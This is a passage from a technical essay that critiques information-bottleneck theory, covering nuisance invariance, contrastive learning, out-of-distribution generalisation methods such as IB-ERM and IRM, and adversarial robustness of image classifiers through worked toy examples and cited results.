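A background feature that correlates with the label is not a nuisance, so the proof's step that sets H(Y|n) equal to H(Y) fails for it. Suppose the label is cow or camel, and the ground (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches it in 89% of the photographs. If the animal is always clearly visible, the label alone is still the minimal sufficient code and has no surplus. But it carries half a bit of information about the ground, because anyone who knows the animal is a cow can guess grass. No sufficient code can be independent of the ground in these photographs.

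That code at least ignores the ground when it identifies the animal. But if the animal is partly hidden, its visible shape might indicate the right label only 80% of the time, while the ground still does so 89% of the time. If the two make errors independently and cows and camels are equally common, a cow-like shape means a 97% chance of a cow on grass and a 33% chance on sand. A sufficient representation must preserve that difference, so even the minimal one keeps information about the ground. The training distribution doesn't show whether the ground is a spurious feature or has a stable relation to the label.

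Achille and Soatto reject a wider definition, in which n is a nuisance whenever it adds no information about the label once the input is known, so that I(Y;n|X) = 0. They consider this condition too weak. If the photograph determines the label, every variable meets it, including the shape of the animal.

Finite datasets create another difficulty, because lighting may be independent of the label in the world and still correlate with it by chance in a few hundred training images. Achille and Soatto want invariance partly to stop classifiers from fitting such coincidences. But their proof assumes independence in the true distribution, while training minimises a loss on a sample where lighting and label are correlated.

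### Inputs outside the distribution

Every quantity in the bound is an average under one distribution. Suppose all the training photographs show daytime scenes, and a code equals the label by day and the opposite label at night, so every prediction at night is wrong. This code is still sufficient and minimal on the training distribution. Its information about the time of day is zero there, as it would be for any code, because the time of day never varies in the training photographs and so has no entropy.

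Achille and Soatto note that they assume sufficiency, without explicitly assuming that the training and test distributions are identical. Sufficiency may be unattainable if the two distributions differ entirely. The day-and-night code, for example, is no longer sufficient if half of the test photographs are taken at night, independently of the label, because I(Z;Y) then falls to zero. To apply the bound to new data, a researcher would first have to establish that Z is sufficient there, which is usually what people hoped to learn from the bound.

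### Independence and response to a change

People who want a classifier to ignore the background usually mean that its output should stay the same if someone replaces the background behind an animal. The condition I(Z;n) = 0 is different because it requires the representation Z to carry no information about the nuisance n. In their paper on control, Achille and Soatto explicitly choose the second property, requiring a representation to be "uninformative, not constant" as nuisances vary.

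As in the XOR counterexample to Westphal and colleagues' argument, the code "Y and (B₁ XOR B₂)" carries no information about B₁ but changes every time B₁ flips. Conversely, when the ground matches the label in 89% of photographs, the label-only code carries half a bit of information about the ground but never changes when someone swaps grass for sand. Testing whether a classifier can recover the background from Z therefore does not establish whether Z responds to it.

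Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions puts any bound on how often a binary output would stay the same after an intervention. For example, suppose a binary variable affects a binary output. In any individual case, the output is always 0, always 1, a copy of the variable, or its reverse. If the output is 0 half the time whichever value the variable has, the data fit a world in which the output never responds to the variable, one in which it always responds, and every mixture of the two.

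If the labels are clean and Z is sufficient and exactly minimal, the code probabilities depend on the input only through its label. Changing the background then leaves them unchanged, as long as the label stays the same and the edited photograph could occur in the distribution. The argument does not apply to the XOR code, which is not minimal because it carries one surplus bit. The MNIST results for VIB do not establish minimality, so a researcher cannot assume that trained networks are close enough to minimal for the argument to hold. It is safer to render the same object on several backgrounds and compare the codes directly.

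### The same label under a different loss

Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on how the user will score the predictions. Two patients with a 51% and a 99% chance of having a disease get the same answer from a classifier that aims only at accuracy, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which is which. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, studies this problem with the distribution held fixed. Suppose an engineer freezes a representation Z and trains a new predictor on it, scored by log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the true label. Even the best possible predictor then has an excess loss of

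H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y),

which is the label information that Z has lost.

Sevetlidis first checked this on inputs with a sign S, which determines the more likely label, and a level T, which sets that label's probability between 55% and 95%. Predictors that used S alone were 75.0% accurate, as were predictors that used both variables. Log loss was 0.562 nats with S alone and 0.504 nats with both, and the difference matched the theoretical value of 0.0585 nats.

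He then trained an encoder with a single noisy output number and a hinge loss, which rewards correct classification but not accurate probabilities. The task was similar, with probabilities from 52% to 98%. He froze the encoder and trained a new network to predict probabilities from its output. The table gives averages over 30 runs, except in the S-only row, which uses the exact best predictor.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) |
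|---|---|---|
| Trained on the full input with log loss | 0.749 | 0.499 |
| Frozen bottleneck with a new predictor | 0.749 | 0.516 |
| Bottleneck encoder fine-tuned with log loss | 0.749 | 0.500 |
| Best predictor from S alone | 0.750 | 0.562 |

The frozen encoder lost about a quarter of the probability information that a code with S alone would lose, but this did not show in its accuracy. Fine-tuning recovered nearly all of that information, so it was still in the input. However, the controls used log loss, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the hinge loss. Another experiment, on images of simple shapes, suggests that the loss function mattered more than the encoder's width. Frozen hinge encoders with 2, 8 and 32 dimensions had log losses of 0.536, 0.536 and 0.533, while encoders trained with log loss had 0.524 at both 8 and 32 dimensions.

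Sevetlidis also used photographs that many people had labeled. A frozen encoder trained on the majority label predicted the full spread of human answers worse than one trained on that spread (log loss of 0.936 against 0.769). It was also less accurate on the majority label (70.1% against 76.5%), so part of the gap in log loss may come from poorer recognition.

These results are consistent with the theorem about nuisances. The bottleneck's definition of sufficiency requires keeping all the input's information about the label, so a code that keeps only the most likely label is smaller than a minimal sufficient representation whenever the label probabilities vary. Engineers usually check sufficiency by measuring accuracy, but they can miss a loss of label information this way because accuracy can stay the same while I(Z;Y) falls.

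### Features reused for other tasks

A representation that meets every premise for one label can still be useless for another. In the coin example, the label-only code has no information about B₁, so anyone who later uses it to predict B₁ can only guess. Achille and Soatto leave this kind of reuse to future work. Such reuse is normal in self-supervised learning, where engineers train an encoder without labels and choose the tasks afterwards.

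Contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervised learning, starts from two views of each image, such as two random crops with altered colours. It trains the encoder to give both views similar codes and different images different ones. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, treat the second view as the label for the first. A sufficient code Z of view V₁ keeps everything it shares with view V₂, and they assume that the minimal code keeps nothing else. For a later task T, they prove that

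I(V₁;T) = I(Z_min;T) + I(V₁;T|V₂).

The last term is the task information in the first view that the second view lacks, which the minimal code loses. If V₁ contains Y and B₁ while V₂ contains Y and B₂, the minimal code is Y, and it loses the whole bit about B₁. The larger code "Y and B₁" is also sufficient and loses nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested this on images by adding a term that rewards the encoder for retaining enough detail to reconstruct its input. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on each dataset. The table gives some of their accuracies for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method.

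| Training images | Test task | SimCLR | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.76% | 85.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flower species | 42.81% | 54.16% |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | 78.74% | 79.21% |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 80.25% | 94.73% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.01% | 61.60% |
| ImageNet | Traffic signs | 95.27% | 96.47% |

The gains were small on the training dataset and often large elsewhere, as the theory predicts. Ordinary supervised training showed a similar pattern. Another method of raising the information about the input kept a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at about 93% on its own task and increased it from 46.14% to 53.15% on flowers. Rewarding the retention of detail too strongly reduced accuracy again, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise.

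Wang and colleagues did not measure I(X;Z), so reconstruction may have helped by making features easier for a linear classifier to use. Their evidence that SimCLR is already close to minimal is also indirect. Penalties designed to remove unshared information barely changed accuracy, but they chose the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy on the training dataset, which could favor a penalty too weak to remove much of that information.

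Later theory has not settled how much minimality matters. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) relates performance on downstream tasks to how close the encoder is to sufficient and how much error the image alterations introduce, and it leaves minimality as an open problem. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) retains minimality as a goal but redefines it as holding the least information irrelevant to an image's semantic content. This avoids discarding useful content only if the method can identify that content before the task is known.

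Standard practice already limits the damage. Contrastive methods usually apply their loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, and engineers throw the head away after training. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue that the head should filter out what the contrastive loss does not use, and they report better accuracy on later tasks with heads modified to do so. Their theoretical case is weaker. With Z₁ for the features before the head, Z₂ for its output and R for the training target, their main lower bound is

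I(Y;Z₁) ≥ I(Z₁;R) − I(Z₁;Z₂) + I(R;Y).

In their model, R depends on Z₁ only through Z₂, so the sum of the bound's first two terms is never positive. The bound is therefore never tighter than I(Y;Z₁) ≥ I(R;Y), which follows from the data-processing inequality for any head.

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of two views that differ by random changes of colour. The contrastive loss pushes the representation it receives towards ignoring colour, which would ruin a later classifier that identifies cat breeds by coat colour. A projection head can discard colour while the layers before it, which engineers reuse, keep it.

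## Compression and distribution shift

In contrastive learning, engineers decide that colour is irrelevant and vary it at random. The bottleneck objective includes no such decision. It is defined on a single distribution, normally that of the training data, so compression removes a spurious feature only if the penalty for encoding it outweighs its contribution to predicting the label on that distribution. This trade-off can favour a feature that stays reliable on other distributions or one that does not.

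### Examples with shape and colour

Suppose a label has two equally common values, and each image has one of two shapes and one of two colours. Shape always determines the label, while colour agrees with the label in 90% of the training images. Keeping both features takes 1 bit for the shape and another 0.47 bits to record which images have the unusual colour.

| Representation Z | Bits about the input | Label uncertainty left | Objective |
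|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0 | β |
| Colour | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 + β |
| Both | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47β |

Shape alone has the best score for every β between 0 and 1. If colour later becomes random or reverses, a classifier that uses only shape still makes no errors.

Ordinary training, where β = 0, does not distinguish between encoding shape alone and encoding both features, but it need not fail. One training image in ten has the unusual colour, so a classifier with no training errors follows shape when the two features conflict, and would still do so if colour reversed. It fails only if something else goes wrong, such as new colours appearing or training stopping before the rare images have had much effect.

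Now suppose that shape agrees with the label in only 75% of the images, colour still agrees in 90%, and their errors are independent given the label. The last column gives the accuracy when colour agrees with the label in only 10% of the images.

| Representation Z | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0.19 | 75% | 75% |
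| Colour | 1 | 0.53 | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 1.88 | 0.60 | 90% | 10% |

Colour predicts the label better than shape and takes the same number of bits to encode, so colour alone beats shape alone at every β. Encoding shape as well as colour takes another 0.88 bits but adds just 0.07 bits of information about the label, which improves the trade-off only if β is below about 0.08. Stronger compression therefore keeps colour and drops shape. The same arithmetic would apply to a reward model if answer length predicted human preferences better than correctness did.

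Compression is not the only cause of the failure here. A classifier with access to both features also follows colour whenever they conflict, because colour is right in three out of four such cases in training, and its accuracy also falls from 90% to 10%. Fischer hypothesises that models fail on unfamiliar data because they retain too much information. This fits the example in which shape determines the label, but not this one, where the colour-only code holds the least information about the label's stable predictor and does no better than the full code.

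If colour and shape agree in every training image, a copy of one is also a copy of the other, so the objective cannot separate them. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, studied a case very close to this, using points in a plane arranged like a windmill. A binary variable A determined which blade a point lay on, and B determined its distance from the centre. B equalled A in 39,600 training points, and a fair coin set B independently in another 400. An ordinary network predicted A with 99.97% accuracy when the variables agreed, but only 58.56% when the coin set B. The boundary between the values of B is simpler than the boundary between the values of A, which may explain why the network relied on B to predict A.

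Sreekumar and Boddeti did not test a bottleneck, but the bottleneck objective would do little to improve the result. Over the whole training set, a copy of B leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about A, and it holds almost the same number of bits about the input as a copy of A. They propose a penalty that makes the learned representations of A and B independent on the 400 special points. This penalty uses the knowledge that someone intervened on B, which the bottleneck objective does not include.

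Varied training data can supply similar knowledge. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that shortcuts become less efficient for a compressed model as environments vary, because the model has to encode every exception. They predict a threshold beyond which invariant representations are more efficient. In the example with unreliable shapes, a predictor fitted to colour has an average log loss of 0.47 bits on ordinary images and 3.0 bits on images with reversed colours. If reversed images make up about 19% of the training set, colour agrees with the label in 75% of images overall and is no better than shape. With a somewhat larger share, a one-bit code should keep shape. Once reversed images exceed about 81%, colour becomes the better predictor again, with its meaning reversed. Ordinary training would also rely more on shape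 as the mixture changed, so this example supports their point about varied environments more than it supports compression.

### When a guarantee is possible

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) developed a theory that separates the two kinds of example. They call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input provides no further information about the label. Shape is fully informative when it determines the label, and it can be even when labels are noisy, provided colour does not help predict the noise. Invariant features are partially informative if a spurious feature adds information, as colour does when shape is unreliable. Ahuja and colleagues expect most datasets labelled by people to have fully informative invariant features, because annotators judge the object itself. They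 make an exception for blurred images, where an annotator may use the background.

They count a classifier as successful only if it has the lowest possible worst-case error over all permitted environments, including ones absent from training. In their main classification model, a fixed linear rule on the invariant features produces the label, and noise flips it with some probability q below ½. An invertible linear map mixes the invariant and spurious features to form the input. New environments may change how the features are distributed but not the rule that produces the label.

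Success depends on the support of the features, the values that occur with positive probability. The invariant features satisfy support overlap if every value that occurs in a new environment also occurs in some training environment, even at a different frequency. Without this overlap, no algorithm can guarantee success in this model when the training features are bounded and the true boundary runs through a gap between the classes.

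For example, suppose two numbers describe a shape and the label is the sign of the first. In the training data, the first number is always at least 1 or at most −1, and the second lies between −1 and 1. The sign of "first plus half the second" also labels every training shape correctly, because the second number changes the sum by at most ½. But the two rules disagree on the shape (0.2, −1), and a new environment could consist entirely of such shapes. Either rule could have produced the training data, so an algorithm that returns one fails in that environment if the other is true. Compression cannot help choose between them, because the two classifiers give identical outputs on the training data and so have the same I(X;Z) there. In linear regression, however, the numerical targets determine the slope even over a limited range, and Ahuja and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for regression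 needed no support overlap.

Even if the invariant features overlap, the spurious ones may take new values. If shape and colour are coded as −1 or 1, a classifier can use the sign of shape + 0.5 × colour. In the example where shape determines the label, this classifier is right for all four combinations, even though it uses colour. But if a new environment contains a colour coded as 3, it misclassifies every image with that colour and shape −1, because −1 + 1.5 is positive. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, ordinary training succeeds if every combination of features in the new environments also occurs in training, and fails if the spurious features can leave their training range.

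This second situation is where the bottleneck helps. Ahuja and colleagues consider IB-ERM, which picks the classifier whose output has the lowest entropy among those that reach a required training error. They assume that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise with zero mean, so Z_spu = A·Z_inv + W. A linear classifier with weights w and v then has the output

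w·Z_inv + v·Z_spu = (w + Aᵀv)·Z_inv + v·W.

The term v·W adds entropy, and removing it does not harm the predictions. If the output is on the correct side of zero for every value of the noise, so is its average over the noise, which is the output without v·W. So any accurate classifier that uses the spurious features can be replaced by an equally accurate one with lower entropy that uses only the invariant features. With support overlap for the invariant features, the replacement also works in new environments, whatever values the spurious features take there. The argument depends on the noise W, because without it the spurious features would exactly copy information in the invariant ones and add no entropy.

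### Adding an invariance penalty

IB-ERM fails for partially informative features, for the reason the unreliable-shape example suggests. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine it with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. IRM requires data from several labelled environments and searches for a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in all of them.

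Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images from one environment and 80% from another, while shape agrees in 75% of the images from both. The best probability to assign to the label that colour indicates is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so no single probabilistic classifier based on colour is optimal in both. A classifier based on shape can use 0.75 in both. IRM can reject colour on these grounds only if the loss scores probabilities. If the loss counted only errors, following colour would be optimal in both environments and IRM would not reject it.

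Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM and the combined method, IB-IRM, succeed for linear regression with partially informative features, whereas ordinary training and IB-ERM fail. The proof requires more than twice as many environments as input dimensions, and the environments must differ in a sufficiently general way. The first condition is demanding for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

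Some problems need both penalties. Suppose that shape predicts a noisy label 75% of the time, the background matches the shape 90% of the time, and colour depends on the label in a way that differs between environments. The invariance penalty excludes colour but not the background. Once the shape is known, the background adds no information about the label, so a classifier that uses both can be optimal in every environment. Storing the background alongside the shape takes another 0.47 bits without improving prediction, so the compression penalty removes it. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows whether the invariant features are fully informative, because it is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both settings.

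### Their XOR example

Ahuja and colleagues use an example to show that compression cannot replace the invariance penalty. The label is the XOR of two fair coins, except that noise inverts it with probability q. A spurious bit differs from the label with a smaller probability, c. They argue that the bottleneck would reject the coins because the pair has 2 bits of entropy, while the spurious bit has 1.

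This counts the bits for both coins, but the representation needs only their XOR, which is 1 bit. A linear representation cannot compute the XOR, but neither could a linear classifier that received both coins, so the example assumes a nonlinear network. Storing the XOR takes exactly as many bits as storing the spurious bit, so the entropy argument fails.

The conclusion still holds, but for another reason. With q = 0.25 and c = 0.1, the XOR corresponds to shape in the unreliable-shape example, and the spurious bit corresponds to colour. Each takes 1 bit to encode, but the spurious bit provides 0.53 bits about the label and the XOR only 0.19. Relaxing the required accuracy to 75% would not make the XOR preferable under mutual information, because a copy of the spurious bit with about 19% of its values flipped at random is also right 75% of the time and holds only 0.30 bits about the input.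 The bottleneck therefore rejects the invariant feature because it predicts less per bit, even when the network can encode it in just 1 bit.

### The penalty in the experiments

In their experiments, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the network's activations or outputs instead of their entropy or I(X;Z). Among continuous variables with the same variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so reducing the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy. But reducing the variance does not necessarily remove information. For example, halving the activations of a noiseless layer cuts their variance to a quarter but leaves I(X;Z) unchanged.

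The variance penalty can still reduce reliance on colour. Ahuja and colleagues analysed the example in which shape determines the label, coding both features as −1 or 1 and using an exponential loss. Ordinary gradient descent eventually makes the colour weight negligible relative to the shape weight, but very slowly. When colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and the penalty strength γ is 0.58, the ratio of colour weight to shape weight is still at least 0.09 in ordinary training by the time it falls below 0.001 in the penalised model.

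A short calculation explains the effect. Let m be an image's margin, meaning the output multiplied by the correct label, −1 or 1. The outputs average zero in this example, so the variance is the average of m², and each image contributes

exp(−m) + γm²

to the total. The same value of m minimises this expression for every image. Only a classifier that ignores colour gives all images the same margin, so the optimum has a colour weight of exactly zero. A standard penalty on the squared weights does not have this property. With the same strength and the same loss, it leaves a colour weight about two-thirds as large as the shape weight.

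The variance penalty therefore does more than ordinary weight decay, at least in this example. But its benefit comes from equalising the margins rather than from limiting the number of bits in Z, so an experiment with the penalty cannot show by itself that lower I(X;Z) improves robustness.

### Results on shifted data

The variance penalty worked very well with three training environments on a linear test that imitates cows on grass and camels on sand. The background agreed with the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the three environments, and its features were 100 times larger than the animal's. On the test data, ordinary training had an error rate of 42% and IRM had 45%, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM both had 0%. With six environments, IB-ERM's error was 2%, but IB-IRM's was 43%. So the combined method can lose the benefit of the variance penalty in practice, even though it has a theoretical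 guarantee in both settings. Ahuja and colleagues blame tuning for a similar shortfall on one of the image datasets, whose results are in the next table.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, two classes with noisy labels | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
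| COCO with coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

In the ten-class digit task, each digit had its own colour in all the images from one training environment and in at least 90% of those from the other. At test time the colours were random. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty strengths on held-out training data, so the 11.5-point improvement required no information about the test environment. But a network trained without the correlation between digit and colour reached 99.0%, so IB-ERM closed only about 30% of the gap.

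This task also does not test the part of the theory about new spurious values. The second training environment assigned random colours to a tenth of its images, so unusual combinations of digit and colour occurred in training. With enough data and optimisation, ordinary training should have learned to classify them. The low accuracy of ordinary training looks more like a result of the slow learning seen in the two-feature example, where the variance penalty has a different kind of advantage.

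The two-class task closely matches the unreliable-shape example. The digit agrees with the noisy label 75% of the time, and colour agrees 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. The rise from 16.8% to 50.2% only brings accuracy to about the 50% expected from random guessing. A strong penalty may have stopped the network from using colour without making it use the digit. IRM and IB-IRM came much closer to the 70.4% of a network trained without the colour correlation, as the theory predicts for partially informative features.

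Those scores also depended on tuning with data from the test distribution. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on held-out training data instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. This tuning missed a good setting because reducing the use of colour lowers accuracy on that data. Anyone choosing β for a new environment has the same problem when the shortcut improves predictions in training.

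Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. Ahuja and colleagues followed the tuning procedure of DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite for comparing methods on unseen environments, without using data from the test location. IB-ERM gained 6.6 points over ordinary training. The size of the gain is uncertain because they report the average of three runs with only one of the four locations as the test site, and the standard deviation for ordinary training was 4.4 points. IRM also gained 4.8 points, although under their theory it has no advantage when the invariant features are fully informative. The assumption that these features are fully informative is a judgement about how people labelled the photographs.

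The COCO task comes closest to the case the theorem covers. In training, each of ten object classes appears on its own background colour 80% of the time, and the test images use colours that never occur in training. IB-ERM improved accuracy by 9 points, to 31.7%, over four runs with a fixed penalty and no tuning. This is the best evidence here that IB-ERM helps when spurious features take new values, although the accuracy is still low for ten classes.

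None of the four comparisons includes resampling, which gives more weight to rare combinations such as a digit in an unusual colour. Sreekumar and Boddeti cite several earlier studies, including the DomainBed study, as evidence that ordinary training with resampling is a strong baseline. In their windmill experiment, resampling raised accuracy on the special points from 58.6% to 68.7%, while accuracy on the usual points fell from nearly 100% to 93.2%. Comparing IB-ERM with resampling would help show whether it improves on simply reweighting the training examples.

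### Choosing the inputs with a causal graph

If the bottleneck cannot identify the stable features, researchers could choose them before compression. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) does this for problems in which a target T is available in the training domain but missing from the new one. The encoder receives only the Markov blanket of T, which consists of T's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, no other variable provides further information about T. The method assumes that the relation between T and its blanket is the same in both domains. It has a linear version with an exact solution and a nonlinear version based on VIB.

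In a simulated example, a few stable causes determine T apart from some noise, and a large group of proxies follows the same signal. In the new domain, the proxies have the opposite sign. Javidian measured performance by R², the share of the variation in T that the predictions explain, which is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. The restricted linear bottleneck had an R² of 0.82, and the unrestricted one had an R² of −15.89.

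This contrast has a different cause from the failure of the colour-only code. The stable causes are fully informative here, so the proxies add nothing. Javidian proves that, in this case, the unrestricted and restricted bottlenecks have the same solution for Gaussian variables if both use exact covariances. The observed gap must therefore come from estimating the covariances from limited data or from the way the program computes the solution. A predictor that reversed the sign of the correct signal would score about −2.5 on these data. The unrestricted model's much worse score of −15.89 suggests that its weights were unstable.

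Compression also does not explain the restricted model's success, which came from excluding the proxies. The proof of another theorem in the paper shows that, for a single numerical target, the linear method gives the same predictor as ordinary least squares on the blanket variables.

The nonlinear version, which does have a compression penalty, was usually less accurate than the linear one. On a simulated gene network, after large changes to three of the 64 variables, the linear version had an R² of 0.57, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear version and −1.77 for an ordinary neural network. Javidian also trained both versions on measurements of 853 immune cells under one stimulation and tested them on 913 cells under another, with each of ten signalling proteins as the target in turn. The nonlinear version's R² was higher than the linear version's for two proteins, the same for one and lower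 for seven. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two versions also differ in the functions they can learn.

In another simulation, doubling the range of the inputs in the new domain produced large errors in both versions. This fits the theory of Ahuja and colleagues, in which support overlap is important.

A Markov blanket would not remove colour from the two-class digit task, because colour there is an effect of the noisy label and so belongs to the blanket. Its relation to the label also changes, and for such unstable effects Javidian suggests giving the encoder only the direct causes of the target. This would leave just the digit, but it requires causal knowledge that the training correlations alone do not provide.

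### Keeping both features and retraining the last layer

Zhang and Bottou, and Kirichenko and colleagues, are associated with the opposite approach to distribution shift, which is to learn a rich set of features and then retrain the last layer for the new conditions. The unreliable-shape example shows what a minimal code could lose. Suppose an engineer freezes each representation and has enough labelled images from the new environment to fit the best possible classifier on top.

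| Frozen representation | Colour reversed, old classifier | Colour reversed, retrained | Colour random, old classifier | Colour random, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 10% | 90% | 50% | 75% |

Even with the colour-only code, a new classifier can easily correct for a reversal by swapping the two labels. If colour becomes random, no classifier can recover the shape from that code. The representation with both features does at least as well as either of the others after retraining, but without retraining it is just as vulnerable as the colour-only code. Wang and colleagues obtained gains by retaining more detail in contrastive encoders, but this supports the argument only indirectly, because their tests changed the task and did not reverse a feature's relation to the same label.

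Richer features also have a disadvantage when shape already determines the label. The shape-only code then classifies every image correctly, even with new colours and no labels from the new environment. A classifier that uses both features may need labelled examples with those colours before it stops responding to colour. Keeping both features is safer when labels from the new environment are available, because the engineer can test which feature still works. Without them, compression to a single feature helps only when the training data, the environment labels or causal knowledge already favour the stable one.

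## Compression and adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack is a distribution shift that someone designs against a particular model, often by changing each pixel of an image by up to a fixed amount. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

Researchers had two main reasons to expect a bottleneck to improve robustness. Alemi and colleagues thought the noise in the code would hide small changes to the input. The other reason comes from an account of adversarial vulnerability that *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) credits to Tsipras, Ilyas and their colleagues. On this account, networks rely partly on faint patterns that do predict the label but that an attacker can easily alter. A code with few bits about the input might leave those patterns out.

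### A one-bit code that is easy to attack

Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and images belong to two equally common classes. A bold pixel is 0 in the first class and 1 in the second. A faint pixel is 0.49 in the first class and 0.51 in the second, and all other pixels are random. Let the code Z be 1 if the faint pixel is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Z always matches the label and holds only 1 bit about the input, so it is sufficient and minimal. No code, including one that reads the bold pixel, has a better score on the bottleneck objective for any β between 0 and 1. But an attacker can flip Z by changing the faint pixel by slightly more than 0.01.

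An encoder that applies the same threshold to the bold pixel gives the same output as the other encoder on every image in the distribution, so it gets the same score, although the attacker now needs a change of about 0.5. The objective cannot distinguish the two encoders because mutual information is an average over images that occur in the distribution, and the edited images never occur there. It also contains no measure of distance between images. As Pensia and colleagues point out, the bottleneck selects the same features after any reversible rescaling of the input. Reducing the contrast of one pixel a hundredfold leaves mutual information unchanged, but an attacker can then defeat a code based on that pixel with a change one hundredth as large.

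VIB's noise does not solve this problem. Suppose one encoder computes 300 × (faint pixel − 0.5) and another computes 6 × (bold pixel − 0.5), and both add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their codes have the same centres, −3 and 3, so the two encoders have the same VIB loss. Yet a change of 0.02 in the pixel value moves the first code from one centre to the other and moves the second by only 0.12. Noise hides a small change only if the encoder has not amplified it, and the VIB loss does not penalise amplification. A penalty on large weights would favour the bold pixel, but it would do so in ordinary training too.

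Compression can even favour fragile features. Korshunova and colleagues used a toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which the label is −1 or 1 and one feature equals it 95% of the time. Each of 100 other features is mostly noise, with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the average of these 100 features agrees with the label 99.87% of the time. Like the single feature, this sign takes 1 bit to encode, but it provides 0.99 bits about the label, compared with 0.71 for the single feature. The ideal bottleneck therefore favours the sign at every β, just as it favoured colour over an unreliable shape, although Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the compression penalty should push a model towards the single reliable feature. If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.6 to reverse its mean, the sign agrees with the label only 0.13% of the time. In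 their experiment, Korshunova and colleagues found that VIB was more robust than a linear classifier, but only when the evaluation drew random codes instead of using their means.

### Early results on attacks and on corrupted images

Alemi and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with a method that searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. The ordinary networks classified none of the attacked digits correctly, while VIB networks did significantly better over a fairly broad range of β. Some of this robustness remained even as β approached zero. Alemi and colleagues attribute it to the approximately quadratic form of their classifier. At least part of the advantage over the ordinary networks therefore did not come from compression.

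"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" reports an ImageNet experiment with a VIB network placed on top of features from a pre-trained model. The attacker took 30 images that this network classified correctly and tried to make it label each one "soccer ball". The attack succeeded on 17 of the 30 images against VIB and on all 30 against the deterministic network. VIB still misclassified the other 13 attacked images, but not as soccer balls.

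The changes were also larger for VIB, with an average Euclidean size of 43.3, compared with 6.5 for the deterministic network and 14.4 for the original pre-trained model. The attack may have missed smaller damaging changes, so these figures are upper bounds on what an attacker needs.

Fischer and Alemi reported stronger results in 2020 with CEB, the tighter version of VIB. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in repeated small steps to increase the model's loss, while keeping the total change within a set limit. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Many CEB networks did better than Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had learned from attacked images. These CEB networks also kept an accuracy of 93.9% to 95.1% on unaltered images, compared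 with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network. Robustness generally rose as the bottleneck became stronger.

In hindsight, two details of this experiment look like warnings. First, the results depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the same attack. Second, when Fischer and Alemi limited the Euclidean size of the change instead, the undefended network scored 66% and the adversarially trained one 45.7%. They concluded that adversarial training generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks, but the attack may instead have worked badly on networks without adversarial training.

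The tests on natural corruptions are separate evidence. ImageNet-C applies 15 alterations, such as noise, blur and frost, at five strengths, and ImageNet-A collects unaltered photographs that ordinary models tend to get wrong. Neither dataset depends on the gradients of the model being tested, so a model cannot score well by misleading an attack. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation.

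| Test images | Ordinary training | CEB |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3% | 65.4% |
| Motion blur | 66.3% | 64.5% |
| Frost | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Targeted PGD attack | 99.9% | 99.4% |

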